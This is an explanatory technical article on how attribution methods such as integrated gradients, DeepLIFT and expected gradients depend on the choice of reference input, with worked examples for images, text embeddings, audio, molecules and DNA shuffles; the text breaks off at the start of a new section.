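# Reference inputs in attribution methods beyond image classification: text, audio and other data

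## What a reference input is and what it does in an image classifier

An attribution method takes one prediction of a trained model and gives each part of the input a score, called an attribution, for how much that part raised or lowered the model's output. An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a number for each possible label. The parts it is scored on are usually pixels, and software shows their attributions as a heatmap over the picture. An eye specialist can use the heatmap to check whether a model that grades a retinal disease responded to the lesions in the photograph, and a developer can use one to discover that a model responded to the background.

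A pixel can raise the output only relative to some starting level. Most methods set that level with a reference input (often called the baseline), a second input that represents absent information. The attributions account for the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the reference. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods whose scores add up to a change in output, Sarpong and Commey (2026) hold that all such methods need a reference, even if it is unstated. For images, the usual reference is a black image of the same size.

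### Integrated gradients, step by step

Much of the research on reference inputs concerns integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to fix a fault in plain gradients. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel alone gets slightly brighter. It fails as a score wherever the output has levelled off. Their example is a model with a single input number $x$, whose output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for all larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

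Integrated gradients uses the average gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. Write $F$ for the model's output, $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the reference input, and let $z_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,x' + \alpha x$ be a point on the line between them. The attribution of the $i$-th number in the input is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(z_\alpha)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

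The variable $\alpha$ gives the position on the line, from the reference at $\alpha = 0$ to the actual input at $\alpha = 1$. In between, the model receives a blend of the two, which with a black reference is a darker version of the picture. The integral is the average gradient over all the blends, and the factor in front is the difference between the $i$-th number in the input and in the reference. For the model that levels off, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying this by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output.

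A computer cannot evaluate the gradient at every point of the line, so it uses $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(z_{k/m})}{\partial x_i} .$$

The program builds the $m$ blends, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the exact integral.

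The attributions have a property called completeness. They add up exactly to the difference in output:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x') .$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at position $\alpha$ on the line. Its rate of change is the sum, over all the input numbers, of distance times gradient. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$, and integrating the same sum term by term gives the attributions. If the computed attributions do not add up to the difference in output, the program took too few steps. This check tests only the arithmetic, because completeness holds for any reference, even a poorly chosen one.

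### The same output, three different explanations

A model small enough to work through by hand shows how much the reference matters. Let $f = x_1 x_2$ and let the input be $(2, 3)$, so the output is 6. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$.

From the reference $(0, 0)$ the line runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The average of $x_2$ along it is 1.5 and $x_1$ travels a distance of 2, so $x_1$ gets 3. The average of $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ travels a distance of 3, so $x_2$ also gets 3. (The step-by-step sum gives 3.15 for each with 20 steps and 3.01 for each with 300.)

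From the reference $(1, 0)$, the line runs through $(1 + \alpha, 3\alpha)$. The average of $x_2$ is still 1.5, but $x_1$ now changes by only 1, so its attribution falls to 1.5. The average of $x_1$ rises to 1.5, and $x_2$ changes by 3, so the attribution of $x_2$ is 4.5. From the reference $(2, 0)$, $x_1$ doesn't change, so its attribution is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 6.

| Reference input | Output at the reference | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
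|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

All three references score zero and all three sums are 6, yet the share of $x_1$ ranges from half the total to nothing. A zero score is therefore not enough to determine the reference. Every point with a zero in either place scores zero here, which leaves infinitely many candidates. We could choose between them if we knew what the numbers stand for, but the formula for $f$ does not include that information. If $x_1$ counted the people living in a house, for example, the smallest sensible value would be 1, and $(1, 0)$ would be a more natural starting point than $(0, 0)$.

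### How other methods use a reference

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which runs both the reference input and the actual input through the network and records how strongly each neuron responds to each. It then passes the differences back from the output to the input in a single sweep, so that the scores again add up to the change in output. To choose a reference, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they used all zeros, the background of the images.

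*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores features using the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the features not yet added still need values. In its common form, SHAP draws these values from a background dataset, which serves as its reference, and averages the model's output over them.

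Occlusion replaces part of an input with filler and measures how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The grey square is a reference input applied to one patch at a time. When it hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was still visible.

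### Two demands, and why black seems to meet them

Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a reference that has a near-zero score and carries no signal. By completeness, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If $F(x')$ is about zero, this sum is about equal to the output itself, so a reader can ignore the reference and treat the attributions as a division of the prediction among the pixels. The second condition is needed because an image full of content can also score zero. For example, someone could minutely alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is exactly zero. As a reference for explaining an elephant, that image meets the first condition, but the attributions would include traces of the altered microscope.

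A black image seems to satisfy both demands. An object classifier scores it near zero for every label, at least for the networks they had in mind, and a person sees no objects in it. It is also a legitimate input, since a camera takes such a picture with the lens cap on. They grant that random noise would signify absence equally well, but prefer black partly because the heatmaps show edges more cleanly. For text they propose a list of zeros, which corresponds to no word.

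Later work has made both parts of the case for black look weaker. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) points out that an object detector, which draws boxes around the things in a picture, does not give a near-zero output on a black image. The idea that a blank picture carries no signal is also based on how it looks to people. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues gave a standard image classifier pictures made only of filler, and for some kinds of filler it still predicted particular labels with high confidence. None of the eleven kinds they tested both removed the information and kept the picture from becoming out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model saw in training, so that its output is extrapolation. They were mainly studying how researchers score explanations, but the finding is also relevant to the explanations themselves.

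Their own remedy was to count an image as empty if it brings the activity just before the network's last layer to zero. The images they found this way differed widely from one network to the next, which is a problem for anyone who wants a universal blank. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) instead picks a reference for each input from the model's decision boundary, where the model's output is tied between labels. An explanation made this way describes what tipped the decision, which may be worth knowing, but it no longer compares the input with an empty one.

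### The Distill study of 2020

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), an article in the online journal Distill, is the fullest examination of the choice of reference for images. It applies integrated gradients to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and varies only the reference.

Their first result follows from the formula. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever a pixel has the same colour as the reference, so that pixel gets zero attribution however steep the gradient is. (The row for $(2, 0)$ in the table above shows the same effect.) With a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale". Any other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. They note that this is in a sense what a reference is for, because a missing feature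 should score zero. However, the whale's black skin is present in the image and still scores zero.

They illustrate the problem with a thought experiment from medicine. Suppose a model works from health records and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and someone explains its predictions with a reference of all zeros. In a health record, zero is a meaningful measurement, and a blood sugar of 0 would be fatal. But the method multiplies by the distance from the reference, which is 0 for this patient's blood sugar, so the attribution is also 0.

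The study covers several other ways to represent a missing pixel, and each fixes one fault but introduces another. Setting every pixel to the allowed value farthest from its actual one removes the blindness, but the result resembles a harsh negative of the photograph and contains much information about it. A blurred copy is closer to the everyday idea of missing detail. However, it favours fine texture, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, and a pixel that barely differs from the reference gets little attribution. Random noise has no such preference, but in any single draw some pixels land close to their actual values by chance, which leaves blind spots scattered across the heatmap.

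The cure for the scatter is to draw many references and average the attributions. If the references are samples from the training data, the method is expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, had introduced the year before:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(z_\alpha)}{\partial x_i}\right] .$$

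Here $D$ is the training data, $z_\alpha$ is again a point on the line from $x'$ to $x$, $U(0,1)$ means that $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The program repeatedly draws a training picture, picks a random point on the line from it to the input, and multiplies the gradient there by the distance from the picture to the input, then averages the results. The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the training data. If the training data in the multiplication example were half $(0, 0)$ and half $(1, 0)$, expected gradients would attribute 2.25 to $x_1$ (the average of 3 and 1.5) and 3.75 to $x_2$.

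Expected gradients treats an absent pixel as having whatever value such pixels tend to have. Since training pictures come in all colours, the method is not blind to any single colour. It takes more computing time, because the average needs more samples to settle than a single line does. Someone also still has to decide which distribution to draw from, and the Distill article raises the question of whether this only postpones the problem. There is modest evidence that expected gradients does better than integrated gradients. Erion and colleagues report it ahead on 17 of 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data, often by about 2 per cent.

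To compare the references, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified photographs, deleted the pixels that each version ranked highest, and measured how far the output fell, with a random ranking as the control. Training data and uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when the deletion itself was a blur, which hints at how far the choice of filler steers such scores. The authors did not put much trust in the test anyway. A photograph with holes in it is out-of-distribution, so a fall in the output may come from the strangeness of the picture and not from the loss of anything important. (The blends inside integrated gradients have the same weakness, as they admit.)

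Judging the heatmaps by eye is also unreliable. In one experiment, a network was trained on images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner gave away the answer. A plain edge detector, which uses nothing from the network, drew a clean outline of the digit, so someone judging by looks would have picked it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it.

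They reach no conclusion about which reference is best. All three authors also belonged to the team that developed expected gradients, so they had a reason to pick a winner, and their decision not to gives the finding some weight. However, they tested only image models (Inception V4 and small networks for altered digits), and their one example outside images, about blood sugar, is hypothetical.

The question is still open for images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 photographs using DiffID, a measure on which higher is better. The score was 0.156 with an all-zero reference, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper promotes a rival method, which is a reason to present integrated gradients as fragile, but presentation alone is unlikely to explain a score that nearly doubles when the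 reference changes.

### From pictures to words and sounds

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "seldom", so a program cannot draw the line that integrated gradients needs between tokens. Inside the model, each token is represented by an embedding, a list of numbers that can be blended with another. Integrated gradients for text therefore runs on embeddings, and adding up the attributions within one embedding gives a score for the token.

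A sound recording begins as a waveform, a list of numbers that records how far the air pressure at the microphone is above or below its resting level, thousands of times a second. Some audio models take in the waveform directly, but many take in a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of sound energy by time and pitch band. To make one, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping slices, measures the energy of each slice in bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch, and takes the logarithm. The grid is laid out like an image, so methods for images run on it unchanged.

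A row of zeros in a waveform is silence, but a zero in a log-mel spectrogram means that the energy in that band is 1 in the software's units, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. True silence would be minus infinity, which programs replace with a very low floor. An all-zero spectrogram looks like the counterpart of the black image, but it can be steady noise in every band at once, depending on the units and any later rescaling.

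Moving an attribution method to a new kind of data raises two questions. The first is whether a program can compute it there. Integrated gradients needs numbers that can be blended and a model with gradients, while occlusion needs only a way to replace part of the input. With embeddings and spectrograms available, the answer is nearly always yes. The second is whether the reference means "absent" to the model, which depends on the data and on the model's training data. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains a classifier of tissue slides that works from embeddings, rejects the all-zero reference because a zero vector may carry an unintended meaning there, and uses patches from slides of the opposite class instead. *FRInGe* (2026) reports that in particle physics, Bardhan and colleagues got more meaningful attributions by averaging over background events than by using zeros.

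A program that computes integrated gradients gives no warning when the answer to the second question is no. For the patient with a blood sugar of 0, it still returns a full set of attributions, and they add up as completeness requires.

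## The first tests outside images: questions, translations and molecules

The 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients also applied the method to two text models and to a model that screens molecules for drug research. In each case, the reference input replaced the text embeddings or the molecule's chemical features with zeros. An earlier preprint, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), described the work on molecules in more detail, along with a test on a different text model.

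### Questions about tables

A program that answers questions from a table can start by working out whether the answer should be a number, a date, a name, or yes or no. People often write rules for this by hand, for example that a question starting with "when" should be answered with a date. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to see whether they could get new rules from a trained model. They trained a text classifier on WikiTableQuestions, a collection of questions about tables, and scored each word of a question against a reference in which every embedding was all zeros.

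The paper prints nine questions with the words coloured by attribution. Much of the attribution goes to words that a person writing rules would choose, such as "how many" in questions with numeric answers. "Total number" also scored highly, which the paper counts as a newly discovered rule. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", the word "charles" pushed the model towards yes/no, which the paper calls an undesirable correlation.

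They judged these results by whether the highlighted words made sense. That is reasonable for "how many", which can be compared with existing rules, but less so for "charles". The model may have learned a bad cue from its training questions, or the zero reference may have caused the method to give the name too much credit. Elsewhere in the paper, they admit that they argued from axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated the model's errors from the attribution method's.

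### A translated greeting

The second text model was Google's translation system of the time, built from LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one token at a time and keep a memory of earlier ones. The method scores every input token for every output token, which gives a grid that matches up the two sentences. In the paper's example, the system translates "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". The method attributes "und" mostly to "and", and "Morgen" mostly to "morning". Again, the only test was that the results made intuitive sense.

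In the reference, the embeddings of all tokens were set to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence. The paper doesn't explain this exception, but the formula gives the markers no attribution because they are the same in the input and the reference. The whole change in the output is therefore attributed to the words. The reference also has as many positions as the real sentence, so the attributions don't include any effect that sentence length may have on the translation.

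The computation needed 100 to 1,000 steps, where 20 to 300 are usually enough, which they attributed to the network's nonlinearity. Despite the extra computation, *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019) applied integrated gradients to a translation model built as a Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

Neither text application includes the model's output at the reference, but the 2016 preprint reports it for an LSTM that predicts the next word. Sundararajan and colleagues took 20 passages, scaled the embeddings of the first ten words down to zero, and recorded the probability of the word that came next. With the embeddings at zero, this probability was close to zero for all but one passage. In that passage, the next word was outside the model's vocabulary. The model represents all such words with one token, which is probably common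 enough to get some probability even without context.

The near-zero outputs are weak evidence that the model treats the zeroed sentence as empty. A language model spreads its probability over thousands of words, so almost any unhelpful input will give a particular word a probability close to zero.

The preprint also judges its examples by eye. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53, and integrated gradients attributed 0.66 to "more", with smaller positive and negative amounts for the other words. The plain gradient, which served as the control, gave "more" a slightly negative score. The preprint prefers the integrated gradients result, as any English speaker would, but concedes that "eyeballing" results is subjective and prone to cherry-picking.

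### Molecules

The chemistry model predicts whether a molecule will be active against a target such as a protein. Its inputs are features of each atom and each pair of atoms. An atom's features are a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks its type, such as carbon or oxygen. A pair's features give the type of bond between the two atoms or their distance in the molecule. The reference sets all these features to zero, so its atoms have no type and no bonds.

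No real molecule has all-zero features, or the blended features on the line between zero and the molecule, where an atom may be 40 per cent carbon and nothing else. In the preprint, Sundararajan and colleagues defended these inputs on the grounds that the network's operations work on any real numbers and that all the blended values lie between 0 and 1. They also speculated that scaling a molecule up from zero activates the network's neurons along the way and so reveals everything that contributes to the prediction. But the network was trained only on whole atoms, so its outputs along the line are extrapolations, and the defence includes no test of how reliable they are.

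For one molecule, pairs of atoms with a bond between them contributed 46 per cent of the score and all other pairs contributed −3 per cent, which leaves about 57 per cent for the individual atoms. A few chemists who were shown the attributions for 100 active molecules immediately recognised important groups of atoms, such as aromatic rings. This only mildly supports the attributions, since many drug molecules contain such rings and a heatmap that favoured them for no good reason would also look convincing.

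The most solid result was a design fault that the attributions exposed in a second version of the network. In one molecule, five carbon atoms all received an attribution of exactly 0.0043, although one of them had a bond to oxygen and another did not. The network had only one convolution layer, the kind of layer that mixes information between neighbouring atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically, whatever atoms they were bonded to. Accuracy alone had not exposed the fault because the network still predicted well, perhaps because an atom's type already gives a good deal of information about its neighbours.

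The network's design confirmed this finding, so it does not depend on how a heatmap looks. However, the finding gives little support for using zeros in particular as the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that two features with interchangeable roles in a model get equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference. The carbons would therefore have received equal attributions under any reference that gives every atom the same values, including all ones.

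*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) later set up a test that relies less on chemists' impressions. It defines 16 made-up rules for when a molecule binds to a target, each based on the presence or absence of certain fragments, and uses them to label real molecules. It then trains the same type of network on these labels and uses integrated gradients to check whether the network learned the rule. The attributions can be compared with the known rule, but a mismatch could come from either the model or the attributions.

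### The argument for an all-zero embedding

The case for zeros in text depends on the norm of an embedding, which is its length as a vector. For an embedding $e$ with $d$ numbers,

$$\lVert e \rVert = \sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_d^2}\, .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the all-zero embedding works as a reference input because training tends to leave unimportant words with small norms. In the limit, a word of no importance would have a norm of zero, and only the all-zero embedding has that norm. They offer no measurements of norms to support this, and they concede that the all-zero embedding, unlike a black image, is not a valid input.

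A word's importance depends on the prediction, but the argument treats it as fixed, since each word has only one embedding and one norm. "And" gives a question classifier little information, but it is the most important word when a translation model outputs "und". "How" and "many" are very common words, yet they determine the type of answer expected. At best, a small norm could mean that a word is unimportant on average.

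It also assumes that training shrinks the embeddings of uninformative words all the way to zero. *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015) gives some support for the shrinking. It reports that the length of a word's vector, combined with the word's frequency, is a useful measure of its significance. The vectors came from word2vec, a small network that learns a word's embedding from the words that occur near it.

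Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, came close to testing the limit directly. They inserted a made-up word, VOID, at random through 482 million words of Wikipedia and trained word2vec on the result. VOID appeared in every kind of context and so carried no meaning. They also made a growing share of real words' occurrences random while keeping each word's frequency fixed, and the vectors got steadily shorter, as the argument predicts. But the length of VOID's vector stayed at about 2.5, whether the word was common or fairly rare. So even in a model that fits the argument well, a meaningless word has a small, non-zero vector, which would be a more faithful reference than zeros.

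### Norms in later models

Other training methods produce different patterns of vector length, and *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) traces the difference to the training objective. In one common form of word2vec, the network learns to tell a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words, and informative words end up with longer vectors. Most language models instead learn to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and their vectors tend to be longer for more frequent tokens. Since the most common words are mostly uninformative ones like "the" and "of", many uninformative words would have long vectors, whereas the argument depends on them having short ones.

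Measurements on language models are mixed. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that in BERT, a widely used text model from Google, frequent words lie near zero and rare ones far from it. That partly fits the argument, if frequent words are the unimportant ones. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found the reverse in the multilingual version of BERT, although it measured the network's output vectors, not its input embeddings.

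The pattern can differ even within one family of models, depending on whether the input and output share embeddings. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, after 10,000 training steps. In the version with separate input embeddings, their norms had barely moved from where they started, between about 0.8 and 1.0. In the version with shared embeddings, the norm rose with token frequency before falling again for the most common tokens. A norm that has barely changed in training reveals little about a word's importance, though the separate embeddings may have changed more later in training.

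Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured norms in four current open models to estimate how often certain tokens had appeared in training. As a zero point, they used rows in a model's embedding table that belong to no token that ever appears in text, so the model learned nothing about them in training.

| Model | Typical norm, tokens never seen | Typical norm, ordinary tokens | Norm as tokens become more frequent |
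|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.23 | 0.93 | rises from 0.78 to 1.11, then dips to 1.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.89 | peaks at 0.96, then falls to 0.79 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 | peaks at 0.86, then falls |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.02 | 1.60 | rises from 1.57 to 1.75 |

In all four models, the shortest embeddings belong to tokens that never appeared in training. In MiniCPM5-2B, 478 unused tokens have the all-zero vector as their embedding. Zero therefore seems to mean "unknown" in these models more than "unimportant", and an unknown token is out-of-distribution. The most frequent tokens have embeddings far from zero. Frequency is only a rough stand-in for importance, but these figures show no sign that the embeddings of unimportant words move towards zero.

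A short vector may not even have a weak effect. Many language models apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's numbers and divides by their spread. As *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) points out, doing this directly to token embeddings evens out their norms. Scaling an embedding $e$ by any positive number $\alpha$ then makes no difference:

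$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha e) = \mathrm{LN}(e) .$$

A layer that receives only the normalised vector gets the same input at nearly every point on the line from zero to the embedding. The exception is very close to zero, because programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Almost all of the change therefore happens right next to the reference, where evenly spaced steps can easily miss it.

### The missing comparison

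The 2017 attributions may still be correct. The two text models were of older types, and their embeddings may have suited the argument better. But the paper doesn't compare zeros with any other reference for any of the three models, so we can't know how much the findings depend on using zeros.

A simple model shows how much the choice of reference could change the attributions. Suppose a classifier gives each word a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, and adds these scores to get a total for "yes/no question". With a zero reference, integrated gradients attributes to each word its own score. If "charles" has a score of 0.5, the name looks like a strong cue. If the reference is instead the average embedding of all words, and this average has a score of 0.4, then "charles" gets only 0.1 and looks only slightly different from an average word.

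Swapping "charles" for another name and rerunning the classifier would show whether that particular name mattered, with no reference needed. Two of the three authors later worked on *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018), which used attributions to find important question words that models ignored, then altered the questions to exploit this. The strongest attacks cut accuracy from 61.1 to 19 per cent for a model that answers questions about images, and from 33.5 to 3.3 per cent for one that answers questions about tables.

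## DNA sequences: shuffled sequences as references

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Proteins that switch genes on and off attach to short patterns in the chain called motifs, such as GATAA. Biologists train neural networks to predict whether a stretch of a few hundred letters is active in a given type of cell, then use attributions to find the letters that most influenced the prediction. If the attributions are right, the high-scoring letters spell out motifs.

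The network takes in each letter as four numbers, with a 1 for that letter and 0s for the other three. In the order A, C, G, T, the letter G is (0, 0, 1, 0). The chemistry model used the same format, called one-hot encoding, for atom types. Nothing real lies halfway between two letters, and a row of four zeros isn't a letter. But simple statistics can describe the background around the motifs: how often each letter occurs and how often each letter follows each other one. A reference input for DNA can therefore be ordinary DNA without the motif instead of a blank.

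### Giving zeros a meaning

DeepLIFT scores an input by passing its differences from a reference back through the network. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early DeepLIFT paper, used an all-zero reference, but only after adjusting the network's first layer.

Suppose a neuron in that layer has weights of 4, 1, 0 and −1 for A, C, G and T at one position, and a bias (a constant it always adds) of 0. The adjustment subtracts the average weight, which is 1, from all four weights and adds it to the bias. The weights become 3, 0, −1 and −2, and the bias becomes 1. An A still produces 3 + 1 = 4, and the outputs for the other letters don't change either. Four zeros now produce 1, the average response to the four letters, so they represent a position where all four letters are equally likely.

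Without the adjustment, four zeros would produce 0, the same response as a G. The attributions would also depend on changes to the weights and bias that don't affect predictions for real sequences. For example, adding 10 to all four weights and subtracting 10 from the bias would leave those predictions the same, because each position has exactly one letter. But the attribution of an A, measured from unadjusted zeros, would rise from 4 to 14.

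### Why absent letters get scores

In the 2017 paper on DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues replaced the zeros with the expected frequency of each letter. If A and T each make up 30 per cent of the background and C and G each make up 20 per cent, every position of the reference is (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). At a position where the input has an A, the differences are

$$(1, 0, 0, 0) - (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) = (0.7, -0.2, -0.2, -0.3) .$$

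All four numbers differ from the reference, so all four can receive an attribution. For the neuron above, each attribution is the difference times the weight:

| Letter | Input | Reference | Difference | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| G | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1 | 0.3 |

T gets a positive score although the input contains no T, because a T would have lowered the output and the reference contains 0.3 of one. C gets a negative score because a C would have raised the output. The four scores add up to 2.9, which is the response to an A (4) minus the average response to background letters (1.1). This sum is a sensible score for the position, and adding 10 to every weight no longer changes it, because the four differences between the input and the reference add up to zero.

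The third reference in the 2017 paper is a set of shuffled copies of the sequence itself. The program computes attributions against each copy and averages them. At the position above, the A scores 5 against a copy with a T, 4 against one with a G, 3 against one with a C, and 0 against one that also has an A. If the letters at that position occur in the background proportions across the copies, the average is again 2.9.

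The two references agree here only because a single neuron without a threshold is linear. A neuron that responds only to a complete GATA won't respond to base frequencies, but it will respond to the occasional shuffled copy that contains GATA by chance. The frequency method runs the network once on an average input that no organism has, while the shuffling method runs it on many possible sequences and averages the outputs.

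### A shuffle that keeps neighbouring pairs

An ordinary shuffle keeps the count of each letter but changes which letters are neighbours. This is a problem for DNA because a C followed by a G is rare in real sequences. For this reason, a comment in *deepexplain vs deeplift*, a code notebook on a Stanford server, recommends a dinucleotide shuffle, which also keeps the count of each pair of neighbouring letters.

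Take the sequence AGATACCA, which contains GATA. It starts at A and returns to A three times, so it consists of three loops: AGA, ATA and ACCA. Putting the loops in a different order gives a new sequence with the same pairs:

| | Sequence | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | AGATACCA | AG, GA, AT, TA, AC, CC, CA |
| Dinucleotide shuffle | ATACCAGA | AT, TA, AC, CC, CA, AG, GA |
| Ordinary shuffle | CATGACAA | CA, AT, TG, GA, AC, CA, AA |

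Both shuffles break up GATA. The dinucleotide shuffle keeps all seven pairs, but the ordinary shuffle loses AG, TA and CC and introduces TG and AA.

Shuffling doesn't always remove the motif. The three loops can go in six orders, and in two of them AGA comes directly before ATA, which restores GATA. A sequence of several hundred letters has many more possible orders, so a given instance of a motif rarely survives, but short patterns can still form by chance elsewhere. This is one reason to average over many shuffled copies.

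Like the black image, a shuffled reference can hide some of what a network relies on. Suppose a network predicts activity only from the share of C and G in the sequence. Every shuffled copy has the same share and gets the same output, so by completeness the attributions add up to zero. That suits a biologist looking for motifs, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know whether the network relies on composition. If the reference had the average composition of the genome instead, the attributions would reflect some of that reliance.

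### Experiments with planted motifs

Nobody has a complete list of the letters that matter in real DNA, which is why *inMOTIFin*, a program for generating artificial sequences, exists. *inMOTIFin* (2025) explains that developers commonly test their tools on simulated motifs and sequences, and the DeepLIFT team did the same.

In the 2016 experiment, the positive sequences were 200 random letters with both GATA and CAGATG planted in them, and the negative ones had only one of the two patterns. The trained network separated the classes well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.907 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In the example shown, DeepLIFT gave both patterns high scores. The control method, gradient times input, missed GATA; it multiplies each input number by the gradient at the actual input. The planted patterns are an imperfect ground truth because the same patterns can also arise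 by chance in the background, which caused most of the network's errors. With four equally likely letters, GATA appears on average about 0.77 times in 200 letters.

The 2017 experiment used motifs for the proteins GATA1 and TAL1, with natural variation. For each sequence, Shrikumar and colleagues drew 200 background letters with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 and inserted up to three copies of each motif. The sequences were split equally among those with both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1 and neither. They trained one network on three tasks: predicting whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was, and whether TAL1 was. A good attribution method should credit TAL1 on the TAL1 task, ignore it on the GATA1 task, and credit both motifs on the task that involves both.

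Every method that needed a reference used the background frequencies. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and the simpler version of DeepLIFT sometimes assigned TAL1 no importance in the task involving both motifs. A version of DeepLIFT that handles positive and negative contributions separately in the network's last layers corrected this. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable reference isn't enough to make every method work. It provides little evidence about which reference is best, because the frequencies matched the simulated background exactly and the main comparison didn't vary the reference. The paper reports only that frequencies and shuffled copies both gave "sensible results".

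Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) made a direct comparison in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*. They took 400-letter regions accessible to proteins in five types of human cell and used standard software to locate motifs in them. They shuffled each region, keeping the pair counts, and put the motifs back in their original places. The negative sequences also contained motifs, so a network had to learn positions and combinations as well as the patterns. For each cell type, they trained two networks and used 10,000 sequences to check how well each attribution method ranked letters inside motifs above letters outside them.

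DeepLIFT with shuffled references consistently beat DeepLIFT with zeros or with letter frequencies. Using more shuffled copies improved the results, but there was little further gain after 20. The choice of reference mattered more than the choice between two versions of DeepLIFT.

This is the best evidence for shuffled references, but the experiment's design favours them. The simulated backgrounds are dinucleotide shuffles, so shuffling a test sequence produces something close to another background generated the same way. Real DNA may contain undiscovered motifs and longer-range structure between the known motifs, which shuffling destroys. The planted motifs are also an imperfect standard for judging attributions, because a network can predict well without using all of them. Prakash and colleagues use this to explain why DeepLIFT did slightly better than mutating one letter at a time, which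 directly measures how the network responds to a change.

### Blends of two sequences

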